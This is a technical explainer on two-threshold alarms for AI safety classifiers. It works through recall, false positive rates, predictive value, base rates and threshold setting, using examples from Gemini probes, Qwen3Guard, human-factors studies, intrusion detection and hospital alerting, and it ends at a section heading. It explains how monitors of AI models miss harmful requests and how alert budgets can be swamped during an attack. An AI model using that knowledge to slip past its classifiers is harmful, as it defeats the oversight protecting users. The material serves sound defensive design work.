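# Three-level alarms for safety classifiers: how thresholds are set, and what they do to false positives and operator workload

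## What a three-level alarm on a classifier is

A safety classifier is a program that scores a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, with higher scores for items that are more likely to be harmful. The people who run the classifier choose a threshold, and any item that reaches it triggers an action, such as a refusal. A three-level alarm uses two thresholds instead of one. Items below both thresholds pass silently, items that reach only the lower one raise a warning, and items that reach the higher one raise an alarm.

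Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, first developed and tested three-level alarms for pilots and plant operators, who have to watch several systems at once and cannot investigate every signal. Much of the vocabulary comes from their work, as does most of the controlled evidence on how people respond to graded alerts.

### One request, from score to action

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a two-threshold filter that they tested at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because they closely resemble questions that security professionals ask for legitimate reasons. For example, a user who asks Gemini, Google's language model, how attackers exploit a known flaw in a particular web server may be an attacker or someone responsible for protecting the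 server.

As Gemini processes the request, it produces long lists of numbers, its internal activations. A much smaller model, which engineers call a probe, takes these numbers as input and returns one score for the whole request. The probe costs very little to run, since Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. The system then compares the score with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- At or below τ₁, the request passes.
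- Between τ₁ and τ₂, a separate language model reads the request and decides whether to flag it.
- At or above τ₂, the system flags the request with no second reading.

Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.9 and the web-server question scores 0.6. That score is in the middle band, so the question goes to the language model. If it had scored 0.1, it would have passed without going to the language model. This saves money because a language model costs far more to run than a probe. It may also improve accuracy. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of requests to a language model, they measured fewer errors than with the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

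Warnings start at the lower threshold, τ₁, and alarms start at the upper threshold, τ₂. An alert is either a warning or an alarm. Whether an item scoring exactly τ₁ gets a warning is a convention that rarely makes a difference in practice.

Operators choose the alarm levels separately from the action each level triggers. In the Google DeepMind filter, a middling score triggers a second automatic check, which need not involve a person. Another operator could use the same two thresholds but send the middle band to human reviewers, or only log it. Another option is fallback, where a less capable model answers the flagged request instead of the system refusing it. When people review the alerts, their time is limited, so an operator may set an alert budget, which caps the number or share of alerts the system can raise.

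### Counting true and false alerts

Judging a three-level alarm requires knowing which items were really harmful and which level each received. An experiment on simulated flight provides convenient numbers. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) had students perform flight-related tasks on one screen while an alarm system monitored two engines on another. The system checked the engines once a second for 30 minutes, or 1,800 times, and the experimenters fixed its behaviour in advance. Here, an engine problem represents a harmful request, and a second without a problem represents a harmless one. The numbers in the silent column are calculated by subtraction.

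| | Silent | Warning | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (engine problem) | 0 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Harmless (no problem) | 1,700 | 80 | 2 | 1,782 |
| Total | 1,700 | 84 | 16 | 1,800 |

Most of the standard measures are ratios between cells of this table.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all items that are harmful | 18 of 1,800, or 1% |
| Recall | Share of harmful items that raise an alert | 18 of 18, or 100% |
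| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that raise an alert | 82 of 1,782, or about 5% |
| Predictive value of a warning | Share of warnings that are truly harmful | 4 of 84, or about 5% |
| Predictive value of an alarm | Share of alarms that are truly harmful | 14 of 16, or about 88% |

Harmful items that raise no alert are misses. This session had none, although the designers had specified a system that would detect 99% of problems. Human-factors papers call recall the "hit rate" and the false positive rate the "false alarm rate".

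The false positive rate is the share of harmless seconds that trigger an alert, and it is easily mistaken for the share of alerts that are false. In this session, the system raised 100 alerts, and 82 of them were false. The false positive rate was only about 5%, because those 82 false alerts came from 1,782 harmless seconds.

The two figures can be close. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, ran an experiment on a simulated chemical plant in which 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. Their alarm systems raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, of which about 39 were false. Those false alerts covered 56% of the sound containers and made up 57% of all alerts. The figures differ much more when harmful items are rare, because harmless items then far outnumber alerts. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making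 and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that an alarm system with high recall and a low false positive rate can still have a very low predictive value if the events it is meant to detect seldom happen.

Predictive value is more tangible than the false positive rate to the person who answers the alerts. Manzey and colleagues assume that operators form a rough picture of predictive value from experience, because they repeatedly find out whether an alert was worth their attention. Operators have no such direct experience of the false positive rate, because it also depends on how many harmless items never raised an alert. After many false alerts, people may respond more slowly or stop responding. This is called alert fatigue or, in the human-factors literature, the cry-wolf effect.

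A warning on a harmless request counts as a false positive because somebody still has to review the request. Whether it is a mistake is arguable, since a warning means only that something *might* be wrong. Wiczorek and colleagues repeat an argument from earlier work that operators may for this reason not hold false warnings against the system, but this concerns operators' attitudes and doesn't change the number of false positives.

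Two more terms describe the scores themselves. The first is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the mean score of harmful items and the mean score of harmless ones, in standard deviations. A large d′ means the two groups barely overlap. Bustamante and Bliss gave their simulated system a d′ of 3.98, which is very good separation, whereas the chemical-plant systems had a d′ of 1.7 and made many more mistakes on harmless items. Moving a threshold changes recall and the false positive rate together but doesn't change d′, which rises only with a better classifier or easier traffic.

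Many classifiers return scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but may not be. A score is calibrated if it equals the probability of harm, so that one in five of all the items scored 0.2 is harmful. A classifier can rank items well and still be badly calibrated, in which case its operators can use the order of the scores but should not treat them as probabilities.

### Why silence counts as a level

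A three-level alarm has two thresholds, which separate silence, warning and alarm. The number of levels is always one more than the number of thresholds. Silence counts as a level because the operator can infer from it that the system found nothing worth reporting. Wiczorek and colleagues count this way. They call an ordinary alarm, which is either quiet or sounding, a two-stage system, and they call a system with yellow, amber and red alerts a four-stage system because the green light that means all is well is also a stage.

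Not everyone counts the silent level, and it is natural to call a filter "three-level" when its alerts come in three grades. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a documentation page for the Gemini API, the system rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. This scale has four levels and needs three thresholds, because "negligible" is the silent level, but somebody who counts only the grades that can lead to a block would count three levels.

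The word "level" can refer to a classifier or to an output band. Kramár and colleagues call their filter a "two level" cascade because it uses two classifiers, a probe and then a language model, although its scores fall into three bands. Before comparing systems by the number of levels given by a vendor or in a paper, it helps to check what "level" refers to in each case.

### Likelihood and severity

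A higher level can mean that an item is more likely to be harmful, or that the harm would be worse if the item were harmful. A single number generally cannot represent both likelihood and severity.

Google's documentation compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe. Because the Gemini API filter uses only probability, a developer who blocks only high-probability content could block the first sentence and allow the second. The filter would be working as designed, but the developer would have set a threshold on likelihood while thinking about severity.

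One remedy is to keep two scores. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for a related service, describes a filter that gives each item a probability score and a severity score, both between 0 and 1, and divides each into the same four levels. The operator can then see when an item is low on one scale and high on the other, but the rule for deciding what to block is more complicated.

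A three-level alarm usually expresses only likelihood. An alarm is more likely to be true than a warning, but the harm behind a warning may be just as great. The way designers present the levels can easily suggest a difference in severity. In the flight experiment, the lower level appeared as a yellow circle with the word "WARNING" and a low tone, and the upper level as a red circle with the word "DANGER" and a much higher tone. To most people, "danger" sounds like a worse problem rather than a more reliable report of the same one. Bustamante and Bliss acknowledged that these cues might affect how urgent the alerts seemed, but they cited earlier research in which the predictive value of alerts mattered more to people than their apparent urgency.

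A middle level can also mean that the harmfulness of content depends on context or on which application's rules apply. The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba defines "controversial" this way in its safety classifier, which sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. The team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls these severity levels, but "controversial" does not mean that the harm is moderate or that the classifier is moderately sure of a serious harm.

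To produce the "controversial" label, the team split their training data in two. On each half they trained a strict model and a loose model, by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and they used both to label the other half. They labeled an item "controversial" when the two predictions conflicted. The middle category is thus the region between a strict boundary and a loose one, much as a warning is the region between two thresholds. But while a reviewer who receives an ordinary warning tries to find out whether the request is harmful, there may be nothing more to find out about a controversial item, and someone has to decide what the policy is.

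### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to grade alarms by likelihood goes back to Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. They proposed that an automated monitoring system compute how likely an event is and convey that likelihood to the operator in the alert itself. They considered a visual alarm that changed colour with the likelihood and a synthetic voice that expressed it in words.

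Wiczorek and colleagues present graded alerts as a way around a problem with single thresholds. Because a missed fire or engine failure can be disastrous, designers set the threshold low, which also produces many false alarms. Operators then learn that most alarms are false and respond late or not at all, which brings back the danger that the low threshold was meant to remove. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses. With graded alerts, the system can still raise an alert at the first sign of trouble, and the operator can tell a weak sign from a strong one.

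Operators who know that an alert is probably false may respond less often, and some of the alerts they ignore will be real. Bustamante and Bliss trace this worry to the same 1988 paper. In the session tabulated above, 4 of the 18 engine problems raised only a warning, so a pilot who ignored every warning would have missed those four.

Later researchers adopted the name "likelihood alarm system" for any alarm whose levels show how likely an event is. The three-level alarm is the simplest kind, and most experiments had used it by 2014, though Wiczorek and colleagues cite the original 1988 study as an exception.

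## How two thresholds divide true and false alerts

Signal detection theory is the usual mathematical model for these alarms. It treats the scores of harmless and harmful items as two bell curves that partly overlap. A score in the overlap could belong to either group, so a threshold there lets some harmful items pass and flags some harmless ones.

In the simplest version of the model, both curves have the same width, and the unit of score is one standard deviation. The harmless curve is centred on 0 and the harmful curve on d′. Each threshold is a vertical line through both curves. The area under the harmless curve to the right of the line is the threshold's false positive rate, and the area under the harmful curve to the right of the line is its recall. The two lines divide the area under each curve into three parts, for silence, warnings and alarms. The misses are the part of the harmful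 curve to the left of both lines.

### From areas to predictive values

Each area is a share of one group, and harmless items may outnumber harmful ones by thousands to one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, takes the sizes of the two groups into account:

predictive value of a level = b × H / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

Here b is the base rate, H is the share of harmful items assigned to the level, and F is the share of harmless items assigned to it. For alarms, H and F are the recall and the false positive rate at the upper threshold. For warnings, H is the recall at the lower threshold minus the recall at the upper one, and F is the false positive rate at the lower threshold minus the rate at the upper one.

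The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of harmful items for each harmless one:

odds of harm in a level = b / (1 − b) × H / F

The first factor depends only on the traffic, and the second only on the classifier and its thresholds. If harmful items become ten times rarer, the odds that an item is harmful fall about tenfold at every alarm level.

### A million requests a day

In this invented example, an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate is 0.01%. Its classifier has a d′ of 4. The operator sets the lower threshold at a false positive rate of 0.5% and the upper threshold at 0.01%.

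1. **Find the thresholds.** In a table of the bell curve, 0.5% of the area lies more than 2.576 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.01% lies more than 3.719 above it. These are the two thresholds.
2. **Find the recall at each.** The harmful curve is centred on 4, so the lower threshold is 1.424 standard deviations below its centre, and 92.3% of harmful requests score higher. The upper threshold is 0.281 below the centre, and 61.1% score higher.
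3. **Count the harmful requests.** Of the 100, about 92 reach the lower threshold and 61 also reach the upper one. That leaves 31 warnings and about 8 misses.
4. **Count the harmless requests.** Of the 999,900, about 5,000 reach the lower threshold and 100 also reach the upper one, which leaves 4,900 warnings.

| | Silent | Warning | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 31 | 61 | 100 |
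| Harmless | 994,900 | 4,900 | 100 | 999,900 |
| Total | 994,908 | 4,931 | 161 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that is harmful | 0.0008% | 0.6% | 38% | 0.01% |

Even with a very good classifier, most alarms and more than 99% of warnings are false. Yet a request that raises a warning is about 60 times as likely to be harmful as a request picked at random.

These percentages are averages over a whole level, and the chance that a request is harmful varies a great deal within it. At score x, the harmful curve is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the harmless curve. This ratio is about 10 at the lower threshold and about 970 at the upper one. At this base rate, roughly 0.1% of requests at the lower threshold are harmful, compared with 9% at the upper threshold. A request that only just raises an alarm is therefore much less likely to be harmful than the average alarm, and hardly more likely than the highest-scoring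 warnings, but a reviewer who sees only the level can't distinguish it from other alarms.

### What the upper threshold adds

A binary alarm at the lower threshold would raise 5,092 alerts a day, of which 92 (1.8%) would be true. Adding the upper threshold changes neither the total number of alerts nor the 8 misses, because the lower threshold alone determines which requests pass without an alert. The upper threshold only separates alarms from the other alerts. In the example, alarms make up 3% of all alerts but include two-thirds of the harmful requests the system catches.

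The operator could instead keep a binary alarm and raise its threshold to the upper value. The system would then produce only 161 alerts but miss 39 harmful requests. A three-level alarm avoids those extra misses only if a person or another program deals with the warnings.

The chemical-plant experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues shows the same sorting at a much higher base rate. Every version of their alarm system had the same lower threshold and raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. The table gives the predictive values they reported and the number of true alerts those values imply.

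| System | Level | Alerts | True alerts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Alarm | 68 | 29 | 43% |
| Three-level | Alarm | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| | Warning | 52 | 15 | 29% |
| Four-level | Alarm | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| | Amber warning | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| | Yellow warning | 34 | 6 | 18% |

Each system raised 29 true alerts in total. The binary system's predictive value is the average of the values at the separate levels, weighted by the number of alerts at each, so if splitting a level gives one part a higher predictive value, the other part must have a lower one. In the plant's alarm system, the predictive value of alarms could rise from 43% to 88% only because the predictive value of warnings fell to 29%.

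A second classifier can do more than a second threshold because it can add new information. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017), an article for managers of defence programmes, recommends arranging detection systems that raise too many false alarms into tiers, which together perform better than any one system alone. The Google DeepMind filter has both a second threshold and a second classifier, a language model that can clear a request flagged by the probe.

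### Base rate and d′

In the next table, the two false positive rates are 0.5% and 0.01% in every row. Harmful requests are a tenth as common in the second row, and the classifier is better in the third.

| | True alarms | True warnings | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful, d′ = 4 | 61 of 161 (38%) | 31 of 4,931 (0.6%) | 8 |
| 10 harmful, d′ = 4 | 6 of 106 (6%) | 3 of 4,903 (0.06%) | 1 |
| 100 harmful, d′ = 5 | 90 of 190 (47%) | 9 of 4,909 (0.2%) | 1 |

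When harmful requests become ten times rarer, the predictive value of an alarm drops from 38% to 6%, although the classifier hasn't changed. Raising d′ from 4 to 5 prevents nearly all the misses, but it only raises the predictive value from 38% to 47%. These two changes are not directly comparable. But a higher base rate could take the predictive value above 50% here, while a higher d′ could not, because even a perfect detector of harmful requests would raise 100 true alarms alongside the 100 false ones.

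With the better classifier, a warning is also less likely to be true, because most of the harmful requests that used to raise warnings now raise alarms, while the number of false warnings stays the same. A low predictive value among warnings therefore does not by itself mean that the classifier is poor.

An operator with a better classifier would probably reset the thresholds to lower the false positive rates. If the new thresholds keep recall at 92% and 61%, raising d′ from 4 to 5 cuts the false alerts from about 5,000 a day to 175, and the false alarms among them from 100 to about one. Nearly all alarms are then true. So the base rate affects predictive value more than d′ does when the false positive rates are fixed, but a higher d′ is very valuable if the operator uses it to lower those rates.

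An operator can roughly check a proposed upper threshold by comparing its false positive rate with the base rate multiplied by the recall. When harmful items are rare and the two figures are equal, about half of the alarms are true. In the example, they are equal at 0.01% × 0.61, or about 6 false alarms per 100,000 harmless requests. For most alarms to be true, the false positive rate must be lower than that.

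### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

This problem arose in computer security long before it arose in AI filters. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that false alarms limit the usefulness of intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's records for signs of an attack. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

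He then imagines a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. He groups the records into events of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of 2 intrusions in 100,000 events.

| False positive rate | Recall | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
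| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | about 2% |

Losing almost a third of the recall lowers the predictive value by only eight percentage points, but a hundredfold rise in the false positive rate makes the alarms almost worthless. Axelsson concludes that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions. He compares his target false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times the target, though a few signature-based and experimental systems came close to it.

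The arithmetic is sound, but its practical importance depends on how people react to false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the installation would see about 100 false alarms a day. In theory, one security officer might be able to investigate them. Axelsson believed that the officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms, because only 2 in 102 would be real. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, and relied on studies of process automation and plant control. He also assumed the base rate, and called for measurements to replace it.

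Later writers on security still treat the argument as current. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher complains that the field does not clearly understand how low a "low" false alarm rate needs to be. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Ndichu, Ban and colleagues describe the rarity of real attacks as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

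They cite *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed about 115 million network alerts at a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's monitoring tool raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of all alerts were linked to a successful attack. This figure is a predictive value because it is a share of alerts. The study doesn't give the base rate among all network events, which would be different.

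In the same data, the predictive value depends heavily on what counts as a true alert. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as true only if the attacker broke in or caused damage. At least another 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, and counting those as true raises the predictive value from 0.01% to at least 27%. A further 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The operator of an AI filter similarly has to decide whether to count an alert as true when the model would have refused the harmful request anyway.

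Base rates and false positive rates also depend on what counts as one event. In one break-in at the centre, repeated login attempts from a single compromised server produced 1,069 alerts. Axelsson warns that his figures depend on treating ten log records as one event. An AI filter might score single requests or whole conversations, so the operator needs to measure both rates in the same unit.

Axelsson's argument applies separately to each level of a three-level alarm. The upper threshold can have a false positive rate low enough to make alarms worth investigating, with some loss of recall. Most of the false alerts are then warnings, and the predictive value of a warning may be as low as the value at which Axelsson thought a security officer would ignore alerts. In the invented example it is even lower, at 0.6%.

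### Alert scores and true alerts in a hospital

All the figures for the invented service assume that scores follow exact bell curves, but real scores may not. The number of false alarms at the upper threshold is especially sensitive to such differences because that threshold lies far out in the tail of the harmless curve. If harmless scores spread 10% more widely than the operator assumed, the same threshold would produce about 360 false alarms a day instead of 100, and the predictive value of an alarm would fall from 38% to about 14%. Operators therefore estimate thresholds from samples of real scores.

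*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) measured how often alerts were true at different scores, without assuming bell curves for the two groups. The system looked for unusual treatment decisions that may be errors, such as a missing laboratory test or a drug that a patient would normally have stopped taking. It estimated how likely each decision was, given the patient's condition, and gave less likely decisions higher scores. It scored each decision using the patient's condition on two successive days and kept the lower score, so a decision had to be unusual on both days to score highly.

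The researchers used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients. They trained the system on patients treated from 2002 to 2004 and tested it on patients from 2005 and 2006. They selected 222 alerts from the test results, covering 100 patients. Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, judged the alerts, and an alert counted as true if at least two of the three found it useful.

Of the 222 alerts, 121 (55%) were true. When the researchers grouped the alerts by score, the share of true alerts rose from 25% at low scores to 66% at the highest scores, between 0.8 and 1. Their system had no second threshold, but based on the published counts, one at 0.8 would have split the alerts into 99 alarms, of which 66 were true, and 123 warnings, of which 55 (45%) were true.

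The gap between 45% and 67% is much smaller than the gap between warnings and alarms in the invented example, mainly because the scores separated true from false alerts only weakly, which limits how well a second threshold can sort them. A randomly chosen true alert had a higher score than a randomly chosen false one 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the bell-curve model, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 within the sample.

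The study supports the claim that a larger share of alerts are true at higher scores, but its percentages would not carry over to a working alarm. The researchers drew the 222 alerts from 4,870 of the most unusual decisions and deliberately favoured high scores and patients with several alerts. Physicians didn't review the cases the system did not flag, so the study gives neither a base rate nor a recall. The judgments of which alerts were true were also uncertain, since any two physicians in a group agreed on whether an alert was useful in only 59% to 80% of cases.

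Some of the false alerts occurred because the system lacked information. In one case, it recommended the blood thinner heparin, which patients normally receive after heart surgery. This patient was back in surgery because of persistent bleeding, but only the written progress notes, which the system couldn't read, recorded that.

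## Setting thresholds from score distributions

When operators set a threshold from a sample of real scores, they choose one quantity to fix, and the others depend on the classifier and the traffic.

| Method | Scores needed | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of harmless scores | Harmless items | False positive rate | Recall, predictive value |
| Quantile of harmful scores | Harmful items | Recall | False positive rate, number of alerts |
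| Alert budget | All traffic, unlabelled | Number of alerts | Recall, false positive rate, predictive value |

A quantile is the score below which a given share of a sample lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. An operator can set the lower and upper thresholds by different methods.

### A quantile of harmless scores

To fix the false positive rate, the operator works from a sample of items known to be harmless:

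1. Score every item in the sample.
2. Multiply the number of items by the target false positive rate. The result is the number of harmless items that may reach the threshold.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, count down that many places, and put the threshold just above the next score.

With 10,000 harmless items and a target false positive rate of 0.5%, 50 items may reach the threshold, so the threshold goes just above the 51st-highest score. Repeating the last two steps with a smaller target gives the upper threshold.

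De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, used this method for monitors that read a language model's response as the model writes it. They tested for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit, but not for harmful content. Each monitor scores every token (a word or part of a word) and raises an alarm if any score reaches the threshold. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy responses in a validation sample triggered an alarm. On new responses to the same kinds of prompts, their probes raised false alarms on 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy responses, close to the 5% limit.

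The 5% limit applies to whole responses, which may contain thousands of tokens, so the limit per token is much stricter. De Negri and colleagues calculated that a monitor flagging tokens at random could flag only about one in 10,000 before 5% of healthy responses raised an alarm.

A fixed false positive rate does not determine recall. On responses from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also tried a false positive limit of 1%. With thresholds set by the same procedure, one probe raised an alarm on 97% of the loops, while a rule based on the model's confidence in its own words did so on only 13%. The number of alerts isn't fixed either, because twice as many harmless requests produce twice as many false alerts.

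The method also needs scores that take many different values. One rule in the study gave a score of 1 to the last token of any response that reached the length limit, and 0 to every other token. Its false positive rate was 0.1% to 0.2%, depending on the model, whether the maximum allowed rate was 1%, 5% or 10%. No threshold could have brought the rate closer to the maximum without exceeding it, because the next lower threshold would have flagged everything. An operator would have a similar problem with a classifier that rates requests from 1 to 5.

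### A quantile of harmful scores

If misses matter more than false alarms, the operator can instead choose a target recall and set the threshold from the scores of harmful items. For 95% recall on a sample of 200 harmful items, 10 may be missed, so the threshold is the 11th-lowest score. De Negri and colleagues suggest limiting misses in this way for harmful content, where a miss can be worse than a false alarm.

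The number of false alerts may then be very large. In the million-request example, raising recall from 92% to 99% would move the lower threshold from 2.58 to 1.67 and increase false alerts from about 5,000 to about 47,000 a day.

Kim, Jang and Jo (2026), in *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT*, set all their thresholds from positive cases. Their service forecasts bleaching in laver, the edible seaweed also known as nori, on the coast of South Korea. Bleached laver loses most of its value, and farmers can add nutrients or harvest early if they hear in time. The model gives each group of farms a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of bleaching seven days ahead. The service has four levels, with three grades of alert above "normal":

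- "Early warning" starts at 0.0940, just below the lowest score of any bleaching case in the validation sample.
- "Warning" starts at 0.1120, the lower quartile of the bleaching cases, meaning that a quarter of them score lower.
- "Severe" starts at 0.1938, their median.

The validation sample had 2,792 daily records, and 176 of them were bleaching cases. Kim and colleagues report the two middle grades together.

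| Grade | Bleaching | No reported bleaching | Share with bleaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 2,524 | 0% |
| Early warning and warning | 88 | 79 | 53% |
| Severe | 88 | 13 | 87% |

The bleaching cases split evenly because the upper threshold is set at the median. The other columns depend on the model. An operator should not simply pick a round number as a threshold. The model's output is nominally a probability, but half of the bleaching cases here score below 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss most of them.

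Kim and colleagues warn that the lowest alert band, from 0.0940 to 0.1120, is very narrow. Yet a third of all forecasts in October 2025 fell inside it. A small change to either threshold would move many farms to another grade, so the researchers fixed the thresholds by rule in advance instead of tuning them. Equal shares of positive cases can produce very unequal numbers of alerts. Over the whole service period, 9.9% of forecasts were early warnings and only 1.6% were warnings, even though the warning band is more than four times as wide.

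The number of alerts also varies widely over time. The service graded 43.8% of farms as severe in November 2025, but none in any month of 2024. About 40% of farms received an early warning in September of both years, although nobody reported bleaching in 2024. An operator who had to send an inspector to every alert could not use the recall target to plan the work.

A lower threshold set for 100% recall depends on the single positive case with the lowest score. The service averages the scores of six models that differ only in their random starting point. The individual models' thresholds for 100% recall ranged from 0.0741 to 0.1247. In one run of a comparison network, a single bleaching case scored almost zero, so the threshold fell to zero and the network flagged every record.

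Accepting some misses can reduce false alerts. Kim and colleagues also report results at the threshold with the best F1, a measure that balances recall against predictive value. At that threshold, the service would miss 26 of the 176 bleaching cases, and the published figures imply that false alerts would fall from 92 to about 18. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does. Kim and colleagues thought it was not, because a missed event can mean a lost harvest.

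The 100% recall may not hold next season, because the researchers used the same records to choose the model and to set the thresholds. Every bleaching case in their data also dates from October or November 2025, so a model could score well partly by learning the time of year.

### An alert budget

To meet an alert budget, the operator ranks all items by score and flags the highest ones until the budget runs out. This method is the easiest to set up because it requires no labeled data.

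In *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested budgets of 20% and 50% on reports of errors and near misses in radiotherapy. Hospitals collect these reports to learn from them, but experts have to read each one to find the serious cases. The researchers trained a language model to pick out high-severity reports and tested it on 115 reports from an international collection, 39 of them high-severity.

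| Alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Misses | Recall | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 5 | 21 | 46% | 78% |
| 50% | 31 | 27 | 8 | 79% | 53% |

Raising the alert rate from 20% to 50% added 13 true alerts and 22 false ones. Beidler and colleagues treated the two rates as alternatives, but using both would create a three-level alarm. The top 20% of reports would trigger alarms, of which 78% would be true. The next 30% would trigger warnings, of which 13 out of 35 (37%) would be true. The remaining 57 reports, including 8 high-severity ones, would trigger neither.

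An alert budget limits recall when harmful items outnumber the alerts. At an alert rate of 20%, there were 23 alerts for 39 high-severity reports, so even a perfect classifier would have caught only 59% of them. When harmful items are rarer than the budget allows for, the budget forces false alerts. At the researchers' own hospital department, 15.6% of reports were high-severity. A perfect classifier with a 20% alert rate would catch them all there, but more than a fifth of its alerts would be false.

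A steady number of alerts can also hide a classifier that doesn't work. The researchers first trained a simpler model on only their own department's reports. On the international collection, it ranked a high-severity report above a low-severity one only 42% of the time, worse than chance. At an alert rate of 20%, that model would still have flagged about 23 reports, so someone monitoring only the number of alerts would not have noticed the problem.

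Beidler and colleagues chose 20% and 50% for demonstration and say each institution should discuss an acceptable rate with its clinicians. The test set is small, so a few more or fewer reports would noticeably change these percentages.

Ranking works well for a batch of reports that can wait. A filter on live requests has to decide on each one before it has seen the rest of the day's traffic. Its operator can set the threshold from recent traffic, but this fixes the number of alerts only approximately. The operator can also keep adjusting the threshold to hold the number steady, but this is risky during an attack. If harmful requests in the million-request example rose from 100 to 1,000 a day while the budget stayed at 100 alarms, the upper threshold would rise to about 5.3. Nearly every alarm would be true, but about 900 harmful requests would raise no alarm.

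### Sampling error at strict thresholds

A strict threshold depends on very few items. If the target false positive rate is α and the sample has n harmless items, about nα of them will reach the threshold. This count varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about √(nα), so its relative error is

√(nα) / nα = 1 / √(nα)

The table applies the formula to a sample of 10,000 harmless items.

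| Target false positive rate | Expected items above the threshold | Relative error | Sample needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | about 4% | 2,000 |
| 0.5% | 50 | about 14% | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | about 100% | 1,000,000 |

Ten thousand harmless requests are enough to set a lower threshold that flags 0.5% of them, or 50 requests. They are nearly useless for setting an upper threshold that flags 0.01%, because its position would depend on the score of a single request.

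If the operator of the million-request service still set the upper threshold at the highest of 10,000 harmless scores, the true false positive rate would be close to the target on average, but could easily be far off in any one case. The 95% range is about 3 to 370 false alarms a day. Recall at the upper threshold could be anywhere from 29% to 73%, and the operator couldn't tell from the sample where in that range it was.

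A threshold that no harmless item reaches in a test sample can still produce false positives in use. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing none among n harmless items is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which is the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. With no false positives among 10,000 harmless items, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 false alarms a day in the example. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the operator would need 30,000 harmless items with no false positives.

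The same arithmetic applies to recall. With 176 bleaching cases and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 3/176, or 1.7%. Even that limit is too low, because the formula assumes independent cases. These were daily records from at most eight groups of farms, and neighbouring days at the same farms are very similar.

De Negri and colleagues published false positive rates on new responses for three limits, which show how the error grows. The figures below are for the probes that read each model's activations without changing the model.

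| Limit set on validation data | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

At a limit of 10%, the actual rates are within about 7% of the target in relative terms. At a limit of 1%, they are 20% to 50% too high. The validation samples had more than 3,000 healthy responses for each model, so only about 34 responses could exceed the 1% threshold. The formula gives a relative error of 17% for that number, and the test sample adds a similar error. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the responses were not independent, with ten drawn from every prompt.

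An operator who cannot collect a million harmless items has a few options. One is to fit a curve to the scores and extrapolate into the tail, but a small error in the assumed spread can then multiply the false alarms several times. A safer option is to leave a margin by allowing fewer items above the threshold than the target implies, which lowers recall somewhat. The operator can also accept a less strict upper threshold that the data can support.

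### Harmful items in the harmless sample

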